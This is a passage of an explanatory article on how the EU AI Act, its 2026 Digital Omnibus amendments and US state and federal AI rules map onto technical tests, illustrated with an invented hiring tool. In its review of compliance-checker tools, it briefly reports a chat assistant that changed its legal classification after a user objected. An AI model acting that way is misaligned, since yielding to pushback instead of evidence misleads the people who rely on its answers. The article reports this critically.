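# How legal duties for AI systems relate to technical tests of trustworthiness

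## The laws, the properties evaluators measure, and the people who judge them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build AI systems, and the organisations that use them, to assess a system's risks, test it, keep records, look for bias and report serious failures. Technical evaluation developed separately. Engineers run a system on test data and measure how often it makes errors, how it handles unusual inputs or deliberate attacks, and whether its results differ between groups of people. Companies offer test results as evidence that they have obeyed the law, but the tests and the legal duties fit together poorly because legislators seldom specify which measurement satisfies a duty, and evaluators seldom know the legal consequences of their results.

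The most comprehensive law of this kind is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers AI in nearly every sector. The EU amended it in July 2026. The United States has no comparable general statute. Companies there deal with a mix of state and city laws, older discrimination law and voluntary guidance.

### How the AI Act sorts and regulates systems

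The AI Act bases its duties mainly on how a system is used. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. At the second level are high-risk systems, which companies may sell only under strict requirements. The third level requires transparency. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives the examples of chatbots, which people might mistake for humans, and synthetic images, audio and text, which must be clearly marked as artificial. The Act adds almost no duties for all other systems.

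An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, judging whether someone should get a loan or sorting CVs for recruitment. Lawyers often call these systems stand-alone. The second is to be a product covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, where those laws require an outside check. AI in robot-assisted surgery is an example. General-purpose models, the large models that can do many tasks and that other companies build on, have their own rules, with extra safety duties for the most capable.

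"Risk" here is a legal category that depends on how a system is used, not on its measured failure rate. A film recommender that is wrong half the time is still in the lowest risk level, while a CV sorter with an excellent test record is high-risk because employers use it to screen job applicants.

Articles 9 to 15 hold the core requirements for high-risk systems. In one line each, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must do the following:

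- **Article 9, risk management:** identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, throughout the system's life.
- **Article 10, data:** use training and test data of suitable quality, and examine them for bias.
- **Article 11, technical documentation:** write down, before sale, how the system works and how it meets the requirements.
- **Article 12, record-keeping:** build the system so that it logs events automatically.
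- **Article 13, transparency:** give users instructions that let them understand the output and use it properly.
- **Article 14, human oversight:** design the system so that people can monitor it, overrule it and stop it.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity:** reach an appropriate level of all three and keep it.

Article 15 is the closest to an evaluator's daily work, but it sets no numerical threshold, so somebody has to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" for sorting job applications. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that the Commission has requested, should eventually provide part of the answer. In addition to the seven duties, the provider must first classify the system under Article 6 and, after release, report serious incidents under Article 73.

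### What applies now, and what waits until 2027 and 2028

A few weeks before the high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, legislators postponed them through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Articles 9 to 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that delays in standards, guidance and the creation of national authorities would have made compliance by the original date needlessly expensive.

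Accounts of the amendment give different dates for its adoption because the procedure had several steps. Parliament took its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decided on 29 June. The act was signed on 8 July, the date in its official title. The Official Journal published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it entered into force three days later.

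Even the later deadlines have an exception. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A significant change brings in the full set of duties, including the conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body establishes that the system meets the requirements. For systems intended for public authorities, the exception ends on 2 August 2030. It has no end date for systems used by private employers, so a firm in 2031 could lawfully be using a hiring tool that nobody has tested against Article 15.

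Much of the Act already applies. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first eight bans and the AI literacy duty took effect on 2 February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. The transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026, when authorities also gained the power to enforce the parts of the Act in force. A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Providers of older generative systems, who had been given extra time, had to start marking their output by the same date.

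Besides moving dates, the Digital Omnibus changes some rules that directly affect testing. To test whether a tool disadvantages disabled applicants, an evaluator needs to know which applicants are disabled, and data protection law restricts the use of such information. The 2024 text let providers of high-risk systems process it, exceptionally and under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends that permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system in their own work, and to providers of other AI systems and models. It also removes the Commission's power to prescribe a template for monitoring a system after sale. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

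Other amendments reduce companies' obligations. All small and medium-sized firms may now use a simpler form of quality management, which the 2024 text reserved for the smallest firms. Machinery now falls mostly under its own product law. Providers and deployers must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it. The amendments keep the seven requirements for high-risk systems.

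### The American mix

No general federal statute in the United States classifies AI systems by risk or requires companies to test them before sale. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and other federal statutes cover age and disability. These laws apply to hiring decisions regardless of the software used. New York City also requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools. The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is voluntary guidance.

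State legislatures have meanwhile passed AI laws of their own, and the federal government has spent a year trying to override them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the attempts:

- Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. It also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from part of a federal broadband fund.
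- In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a draft policy statement. Under it, a law like Colorado's would give way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

None of these is a statute, and none repeals a state law. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and the group argues that the Federal Trade Commission has none either. This is an advocate's reading, and the courts have not settled the question. Meanwhile, ABC News reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

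Congress could override state law but so far has not. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would keep generally applicable law and rules for deployers. Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of November that Trahan has since called for a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Even if the bill passed, an employer that buys a hiring tool would keep most of its present duties, because they come from discrimination law and rules for deployers.

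Colorado came closest to a European-style statute but scaled it back before it took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination by high-risk systems, run risk programmes and carry out impact assessments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's statement that Colorado rewrote the law "before any court ruled" on the suits can therefore be true only of rulings on their merits. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB26-189, on 14 May. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry.

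According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law replaces all three of those duties with notices to consumers, disclosures after an adverse decision and some limited rights. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), so neither Colorado law is in operation in December 2026. The change matters to evaluators because a duty to prevent discrimination gives a company a much stronger reason to measure differences between groups than a duty to tell applicants about the software does.

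### What evaluators measure

Two lists of trustworthiness properties come up often in this field. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published seven requirements in 2019: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. NIST's 2023 framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

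The lists overlap heavily, but their starting points differ. The European group began from ethics and fundamental rights, so its list puts human oversight first and includes the environment. NIST treats validity as the basis for all the other properties, because security or ease of explanation is of little use in a system that does not do its job.

Some of these properties are much easier to measure than others. An evaluator can run a hiring tool on a thousand old applications and count the errors, change the layout of a CV and see whether the score changes, or compare the scores of women and men. No test set can measure accountability, which depends on whether somebody in the company answers for what the tool does. The EU's legislators were thinking mostly of the measurable properties. In recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus, they named the risks behind the high-risk requirements as bias, unpredictable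 behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency.

*Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) names two ways of looking at such properties. Functional trustworthiness means that the system works with sufficient technical reliability and safety, while normative trustworthiness means that it meets the laws and standards that apply to it.

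A system can meet legal duties without doing well on technical tests, and vice versa. Suppose a hiring tool predicts almost perfectly which applicants a firm's recruiters would have invited. If those recruiters used to pass over older people, the tool will reliably do the same, and the employer may be breaking discrimination law even though the system scores very well on its accuracy test. A provider can also keep complete logs, clear instructions and an extensive technical file for a tool that ranks people barely better than chance.

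So far, the evidence that this gap causes trouble in practice comes from data protection. Research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, found that developers struggled to connect legal requirements with technical choices. Di Scala and colleagues expect the same under the AI Act because it was also introduced without techniques for meeting its requirements. Their forecast rests on analogy, but it is plausible, since the EU has had to postpone the high-risk requirements partly because standards were lacking.

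Their remedy is a shared vocabulary. A developer would describe each component of a system by its function, such as ranking items or summarising text, and link that function to the legal principles it supports, harms or might affect. In their example, a recommender supports robustness because it behaves consistently, but may worsen bias because it favours items that are already popular. The vocabulary is a first design that has not been tried on real systems, and its designers warn against treating it as a stamp of approval. In hiring, for instance, a provider who knows that ranking may worsen bias knows where to test, but not how large a difference between groups the law will tolerate.

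### An invented hiring tool and the people around it

A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates the division of labour. A company sells the tool to employers in Germany and New York City. It scores each job application from 0 to 100 and ranks the applications for each vacancy, and recruiters interview the people at the top of the list. One employer receives 200 applications for a post and interviews the 20 people with the highest scores. The recruiters could read the other 180 applications, but they rarely do. The company is redesigning the tool and will release the new version in Germany after 2 December 2027, so the exception for older systems will not cover it.

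The company is the *provider*, because it develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. It must do most of the work under Articles 9 to 15. Each German employer is a *deployer*. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and monitor the system's performance. In New York, by contrast, the main duties fall on the employer, and the company that wrote the software faces them mainly as demands from its customers.

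An *evaluator*, who may be an employee of the provider or an outside specialist, tests the tool and reports the results. The evaluator may well find that scores change by four points (an invented figure) when an applicant saves the same CV in a different format. A *legal reviewer*, meaning anyone whose job is to judge whether a company has met a duty, then assesses whether a tool with that weakness is robust enough for Article 15. The reviewer is usually the provider's own lawyer or compliance officer at first, and later may be an authority.

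Some high-risk systems must also pass a check by an *outside assessment body* (a "notified body" in the AI Act) before sale. Among the stand-alone systems of Annex III, this currently applies only to biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, as recital 43 of the Digital Omnibus confirms. The provider of the hiring tool will therefore do its own assessment. It is quite possible that nobody outside the company will have looked at the test results before the first German employer starts using the tool.

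After a system is released, a *market surveillance authority* can investigate it, demand documents and have it taken off the market. This authority is the public body that enforces the Act, and is normally a national one. The AI Office, part of the Commission, generally takes over the role when the same corporate group makes both a system and the general-purpose model underneath it. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. American law has no general counterpart. Courts and agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission usually examine a hiring tool only after someone has complained about a decision.

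For the hiring tool, the table below sets each kind of duty beside the closest thing that an evaluator could measure.

| Duty | Nearest measurable property | What that property leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | How often recruiters' choice of interviewees follows the ranking | The intended purpose, which the provider states and a legal reviewer compares with Annex III |
| Testing | Accuracy, stability under changed inputs, resistance to attack | What level is "appropriate" for decisions about jobs |
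| Documentation | Share of the required items in the file; whether a second evaluator can reproduce the results | Whether the file gives a true and sufficient account of the system |
| Bias | Differences between groups in scores, errors or selection rates | Whether the law permits the difference; groups for which the provider has no data |
| Incidents | Error rates, complaints and shifts in scores during use | Whether the tool led to a harm, and whether the Act lists that harm |

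## Deciding which legal duties apply to a system

The provider of the hiring tool has to classify it before planning any tests, because Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. The provider first asks whether its software is an AI system, which company counts as the provider, and whether the Act bans the use. If the use is allowed, the provider checks whether the system is high-risk, either through a product safety law or through the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, and whether an exception applies. It then records the answers. Most of the evidence is in manuals, contracts and sales brochures, so a lawyer can often finish the classification before an evaluator has run the software.

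The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines explaining Article 6 with practical examples, but the Commission missed that date. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause in the high-risk rules, largely because guidance and standards were missing.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, with separate parts on general principles, regulated products and Annex III. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, still listed the guidelines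 as outstanding in July, and the final version appears not to have come out by early December. The examples below come from the draft, so they may change. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that departs from them should still expect to explain why, because authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading.

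### Is it an AI system, and who is its provider?

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The hiring tool qualifies because its model learned from old applications how to score new ones. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a spreadsheet that discards every application without a driving licence would not qualify.

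The provider is normally the developer. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that buys the hiring tool and rebrands it for its subsidiaries could therefore take on the provider's duties.

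The rest of the analysis depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use for which the provider intends the system, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In the draft, the European Commission considers that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the product's examples or advertising promote them. It also treats a system sold for a broad range of tasks, without consistent limits, as intended for high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable.

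The way a supplier describes its software can determine which company is the provider and therefore has the testing duties. Suppose a German employer asks a general chatbot to rank its job applicants. If the chatbot's supplier has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the supplier has advertised the chatbot for any office task and excluded nothing, then on the Commission's reading recruitment was already part of the intended purpose, so the supplier is the provider and the employer is only a deployer.

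When the provider role passes to another company, Article 25 generally requires the original supplier to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union made this duty enforceable with fines.

### Bans and regulated products

A ban takes precedence over the high-risk rules. If the hiring tool's provider added a video module to infer applicants' emotions from their faces, the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace would probably apply, and good test results would not make the module lawful. Whether the ban applies also depends on the data source. The European Commission counts facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the wording of a text. A module that judged the tone of a cover letter would probably fall outside the ban, although it would still be part of a high-risk system.

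Test results can decide whether one of the bans applies. The new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material also covers systems not intended for this purpose. According to the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, a provider may not sell a system if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable, adequate safeguards. An evaluator can test whether the outcome is reproducible and whether safeguards hold against known ways around them, but whether the safeguards were reasonable for that system is a legal judgment.

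Under Article 6(1), the product route to high-risk status, a system's classification often depends on whether it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes functions that serve only to assist users, improve performance or add convenience.

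Software that shortens waiting times for a lift by predicting demand has no safety function in this sense, but it would still be a safety component if a malfunction could endanger passengers. Engineers are better placed than lawyers to judge whether it could, so technical analysis plays a larger part in classifying products than in applying Annex III. The hiring tool is not part of any product covered by Annex I, so its provider can move on to the next step.

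### The listed uses and their exceptions

Annex III names eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and lists particular uses within each. It covers only those uses, however sensitive the area. Point 4(a) covers systems intended to recruit or select people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates.

One of the European Commission's examples is a ranking tool, closely resembling the invented hiring tool, that compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores or a list of the top five candidates. Recruiters can overrule it, but the Commission still classifies it as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Human involvement does not change what a system is for, so it does not affect whether a use is on the list. The provider of the hiring tool therefore cannot avoid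 the high-risk classification by arguing that recruiters are free to read the other 180 applications.

A system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category by meeting any one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3). The Commission reads these narrowly, in light of the general condition that the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The table applies the exceptions to hiring software, following the draft's examples and explanations.

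| Exception | Software that could qualify | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register | Marking applicants as more or less suitable |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flags contradictions in a recruiter's finished assessment | Proposing a substantially different assessment |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looks for inconsistencies in anonymised records of past hiring | Evaluating individual recruiters |
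| Preparatory task | Converts file formats and sorts degrees into standard categories | Producing a suitability score |

The hiring tool's provider could not avoid the rule by arguing that ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision, because the draft rules out that argument for any output that evaluates the particular case, such as a score from 0 to 100. The provider also could not split the tool into a CV reader, a skills extractor and a ranking module and claim an exception for each. The Commission assesses modules together if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals.

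A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if the argument about preparation succeeds. Article 6(3) takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The hiring tool automatically processes CVs, which are personal data, and produces a score that predicts how suitable a person is for a job. This meets the definition, so no exception is available.

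The rule protects anyone the system profiles. In another of the Commission's examples, software that looks for deviations from a company's earlier hiring patterns loses the exception because it profiles the interviewers by evaluating their personal characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from the result.

### What the provider must record

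A provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before release and register the system in a public EU database. According to the European Commission, the assessment should describe the system's intended purpose and explain why the system falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile people. Market surveillance authorities can ask for this document at any time. If an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules, the authority can penalize the provider and order it to comply.

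The European Union's Omnibus deleted two items from the required database entry: the short summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk, and the list of member states where the system is available. An employer can still look up which exception a provider claims, as the Commission encourages buyers to do, but will have to ask the provider for the reasoning.

Article 6 requires a company to write an assessment only if its system has a listed use and the company claims an exception. A company that decides its software has no listed use need not document that decision, even though a mistake would have the same consequences as wrongly claiming an exception. Keeping a record would still be sensible.

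The record for the hiring tool can be brief. It would identify the version, quote the intended purpose from the sales materials, and state that Annex III, point 4(a) applies and that no exception is available because the tool profiles people. It should also list changes that would require the provider to revisit the classification, such as adding a video module or using the tool in deciding promotions. A provider that classifies its tool only when the high-risk rules start to apply will have no time left to do the testing.

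### Why a high-risk label is not a measurement of risk

Engineers assess risk by estimating how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose one ranking tool wrongly screens out 2 of every 100 suitable applicants and another wrongly screens out 30. An engineer would consider the second tool much riskier, but Article 6 puts both in the same category and would keep them there even if their error rates fell to zero. The European Commission states in the draft that there is no separate assessment of whether a system poses a significant risk, or any risk, beyond the conditions in Article 6(3).

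A system outside the high-risk category can still do harm. The Commission's examples of exempt software include a tool that schedules interviews and arranges sign language interpretation for applicants who request it. If the tool regularly lost those requests, deaf applicants could miss their chance at a job. An evaluator could measure how often the tool loses requests, but the result would not make it high-risk.

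Classifying a system by its stated purpose is practical because providers must classify it before release, when they have no data from real use. If test results could remove a system from the category, its provider would be tempted to choose a flattering test. An authority can also check a stated purpose against a brochure much more easily than it can check an error rate. But the provider of an excellent system has the same duties as the provider of a poor one, so classification gives providers no reason to improve their systems.

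The law does use estimates of harm at other points. The Commission reviews the list in Annex III every year and can add uses whose risks are comparable to those of uses already listed. Once a system is classified as high-risk, Article 9 requires its provider to estimate and reduce that system's risks.

Measurement might also help in a borderline case under Article 6(3). For example, a hiring tool might only list applications in order of arrival and flag incomplete ones. Its provider would claim that it does not materially influence who gets an interview. An evaluator could show recruiters the same past applications in several orders and compare their choices. If the order made a clear difference, the provider's claim would look weak. The law does not specify how large a difference counts as material, so a legal reviewer would still have to decide.

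### A numerical trigger for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the extra safety duties depend first on how much computation was used in training. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the amount of computation is a rough substitute for measuring them.

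Engineers usually estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. The following two models, both hypothetical, have each learned from 15 trillion tokens:

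- With 70 billion parameters, the estimate is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.
- With 400 billion parameters, it is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than three times the threshold.

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would cross it if its provider trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead.

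Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, has an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas recital 111 of the Act includes computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. A provider whose estimate is close to 10²⁵ therefore needs a more complete count.

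Even an exact count of training computation would be an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Better data and training methods produce a more capable model from the same computation, and a small model can acquire much of a larger one's ability by learning from its outputs. Some models also perform far better when they have more time to work on an answer or can use outside tools, and the count excludes that computation. It also doesn't measure how many people use the model or how well its safeguards work.

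The Act allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria in Annex XIII that include benchmark results and the number of users. It can also amend the threshold as technology changes. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

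A general-purpose model's classification depends on its capabilities, for which computation is the first indicator, so test results can help its provider contest the classification. A hiring tool is high-risk because it is used in recruitment, whatever the size of the model it runs on, so its provider cannot use test results to contest that classification. If the tool runs on a large general-purpose model, both sets of rules apply.

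### What automated compliance checkers cover

Small companies often have no lawyer who knows the AI Act, and some free online tools offer to classify their systems for them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 such tools, selected from 45 candidates. Eight are questionnaires, including one run by the European Commission. Two are chat assistants. The other two analyse technical material, such as a model's documentation or, for COMPL-AI, its benchmark results.

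The researchers wrote six scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act:

- emotion recognition at work
- CV screening
- a shop's chatbot
- a general-purpose model
- a spam filter
- a model used only for research

They entered every scenario into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. Separately, they checked which of 18 articles each of the 12 tools covers.

| Provisions of the AI Act | Tools covering them, out of 12 |
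|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) and high-risk classification (Article 6) | 10 each |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) and systemic-risk classification (Article 51) | 9 each |
| Requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 9 to 15) | 4 or 5 each |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) and registration (Article 49) | 3 each |

The questionnaires cover less of the law where it requires evidence. A provider can answer questions about a system's purpose and sector from memory, and a questionnaire can use the answers to assign a category. But judging whether a hiring tool meets Article 10 or 15 requires someone to examine its training data and test results, which a few multiple-choice questions cannot replace. Six of the eight questionnaires adapt their questions to earlier answers, and none of those six covers Articles 9 to 15. The two technical tools cover most of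 these articles because they work from documents or model outputs, but they omit Articles 5 and 6. Only the two chat assistants cover Articles 5, 6 and 9 to 15, and their coverage may depend on what the user asks.

Some tools also misclassify systems. One questionnaire labelled a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected real-time biometric identification, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement in public places. Users had to give an inaccurate answer to continue. A chat assistant classified the same system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk, the correct answer, when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, an assistant changed its answer after the user objected. Tao and colleagues found no tool that checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a conclusion.

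The reports were often vague as well. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedging expression, such as a word that marks a statement as possible or conditional. The averages for individual questionnaires ranged from 34% to 92%. Many sentences with words like "must" or "should" named a duty without explaining how to fulfil it. Of 220 sentences containing such words, the researchers classified only 52 as instructions.

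The hedging measure counts words from a list developed for scientific texts, and it cannot distinguish evasion from a condition in the law. For example, "If you are a provider, Article 16 applies" is conditional because the duty itself is conditional. The questionnaire with the highest hedging rate also produced the shortest reports, at about three sentences each, so one sentence changes its score considerably. The researchers describe the measure as a screening indicator and accept that some hedging is appropriate.

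The coverage figures show whether a tool deals with an article, not how well. A tool can mention data governance without assessing any data, and the researchers did not establish a correct legal answer against which to score every report. Two annotators settled their disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they had agreed. Faulting a tool for omitting Article 15 is also a little unfair if its designers meant it only to identify a risk category. The difference in coverage between classification and the later requirements is large enough to hold despite these limitations, but small differences between individual tools are probably not meaningful. The study also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the remaining duties, so it does not show whether the checkers have been updated to reflect the Omnibus.

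## Turning a legal duty into a test

The provider of the hiring tool knows that Articles 9 to 15 apply, but not what to measure. Article 15 requires only an "appropriate level" of accuracy, so somebody first has to write a test specification. This states what the evaluator will measure, on which data and with which metric, and how the provider will judge the result.

Few people have all the knowledge needed to turn a legal duty into a test. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a model of how companies and regulators learn from applying the AI Act, gives robustness as an example. An engineer assessing it will look for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work, and both need someone who knows the system's field, which for the hiring tool is recruitment.

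### From "appropriate level" to a number

The translation has seven steps. The table applies them to the accuracy of the hiring tool, and all its figures are invented.

| Step | Choice for the hiring tool | Who is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | "Appropriate level" of accuracy in Article 15 | Lawyer |
| Interest protected | A suitable applicant's chance of getting the job | Lawyer, recruitment expert |
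| Property | Ability to place suitable applicants among those interviewed | Recruitment expert, engineer |
| Metric | Hit rate among the top 20 | Engineer |
| Data and conditions | 20 past German vacancies with 200 applications each | Engineer, recruitment expert; lawyer for data protection |
| Threshold | An average of at least 70% in each group of occupations | All three |
| Part left to judgment | Whether 70% is appropriate, and what follows from a weak result | Lawyer, advised by the other two |

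The lawyer starts by reading the provisions that help interpret the phrase. Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so "appropriate" depends on what the tool is for and on what comparable tools achieve. Article 15 also requires the provider to declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use, so employers will see the number.

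A ranking tool that puts an unsuitable person on the interview list wastes an hour of a recruiter's time, but one that leaves out a suitable person takes away that person's chance of a job. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so the lawyer will care more about suitable people being left out.

The provider defines accuracy as the tool's ability to place suitable applicants among those interviewed, and a recruitment expert writes down what "suitable" means for each post. Employers already have past recruiters' decisions on record, so agreement with them would be easiest to test, but the provider doesn't use this measure because it would reward the tool for repeating the recruiters' prejudices.

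The choice of metric matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 25 of the 200 applicants for a post are suitable and that the tool's top 20 contains 15 of them. The usual measure of accuracy is the share of all cases classified correctly. The tool is right about those 15 people and about 170 unsuitable people further down, which makes 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. A tool that rejected everybody would be right about 175 people and score 87.5% without finding a single suitable applicant. The engineer therefore chooses a metric that ignores correct rejections:

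hit rate = suitable applicants in the top *k* ÷ the smaller of *k* and *S*

Here *k* is the number of interviews and *S* the number of suitable applicants, so the bottom of the fraction is the most suitable applicants that any ranking could select for interview. The tool's hit rate is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Ten of the 25 suitable applicants miss out. Any ranking would leave out at least five, because there are only 20 interviews, and the other five lose their places to unsuitable applicants. Random selection would find 2.5 suitable people on average, a hit rate of 12.5%.

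Hiring records cannot supply the correct answers for this test because they show only how well the people who were hired performed. Two recruitment experts therefore judge all 4,000 applications without seeing the scores. The tool must not have been trained on these applications, and they must be in the language and file formats that German applicants use.

Two pilots in *MARLA* show what experts in the field contribute to a test. Covenance, an Italian start-up, makes an AI agent that helps companies write data protection impact assessments. No data protection specialist took part in the testing, so the evaluators had to assume what the correct answers were, which limited what the results could show. They still found such large differences between English, Italian and French that a test in one language would have been misleading. At a Luxembourg bank, by contrast, customer service staff helped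 plan a bias test of the bank's chatbot. The list of sensitive categories grew from seven to eleven, and the staff sketched more than a hundred realistic test questions.

The provider can set the threshold by comparing the tool with rival products and with people. Suppose experienced recruiters, reading the same applications at their normal speed, reach a hit rate of 68%. The provider then sets the threshold at 70% for each group of occupations and writes it down before the test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result.

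The tool then averages 80% on 12 vacancies for office posts and 60% on 8 vacancies in skilled trades. It fails in the trades because the specification requires 70% in each group, even though its overall average is 72%. Twenty vacancies also leave considerable statistical uncertainty. The provider can improve the tool or restrict its intended purpose to office work. A legal reviewer still has to decide whether 70% is appropriate. Being slightly better than a hurried recruiter may not be enough for software that repeats the same mistakes at hundreds of employers.

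Translating a legal duty into a test can go wrong even when every calculation is correct. If the provider had tested how often the tool agreed with past recruiters, the tool might have scored 95%. A reviewer who saw only "accuracy: 95%" could not have known that the number had little to do with the interest the law protects, so the reviewer needs the test's specification as well as its result.

### Measuring, inspecting and judging

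Accuracy suits this procedure because an evaluator can count the hits. Other duties need a different kind of check.

| Kind of check | Example of a duty | Evidence for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
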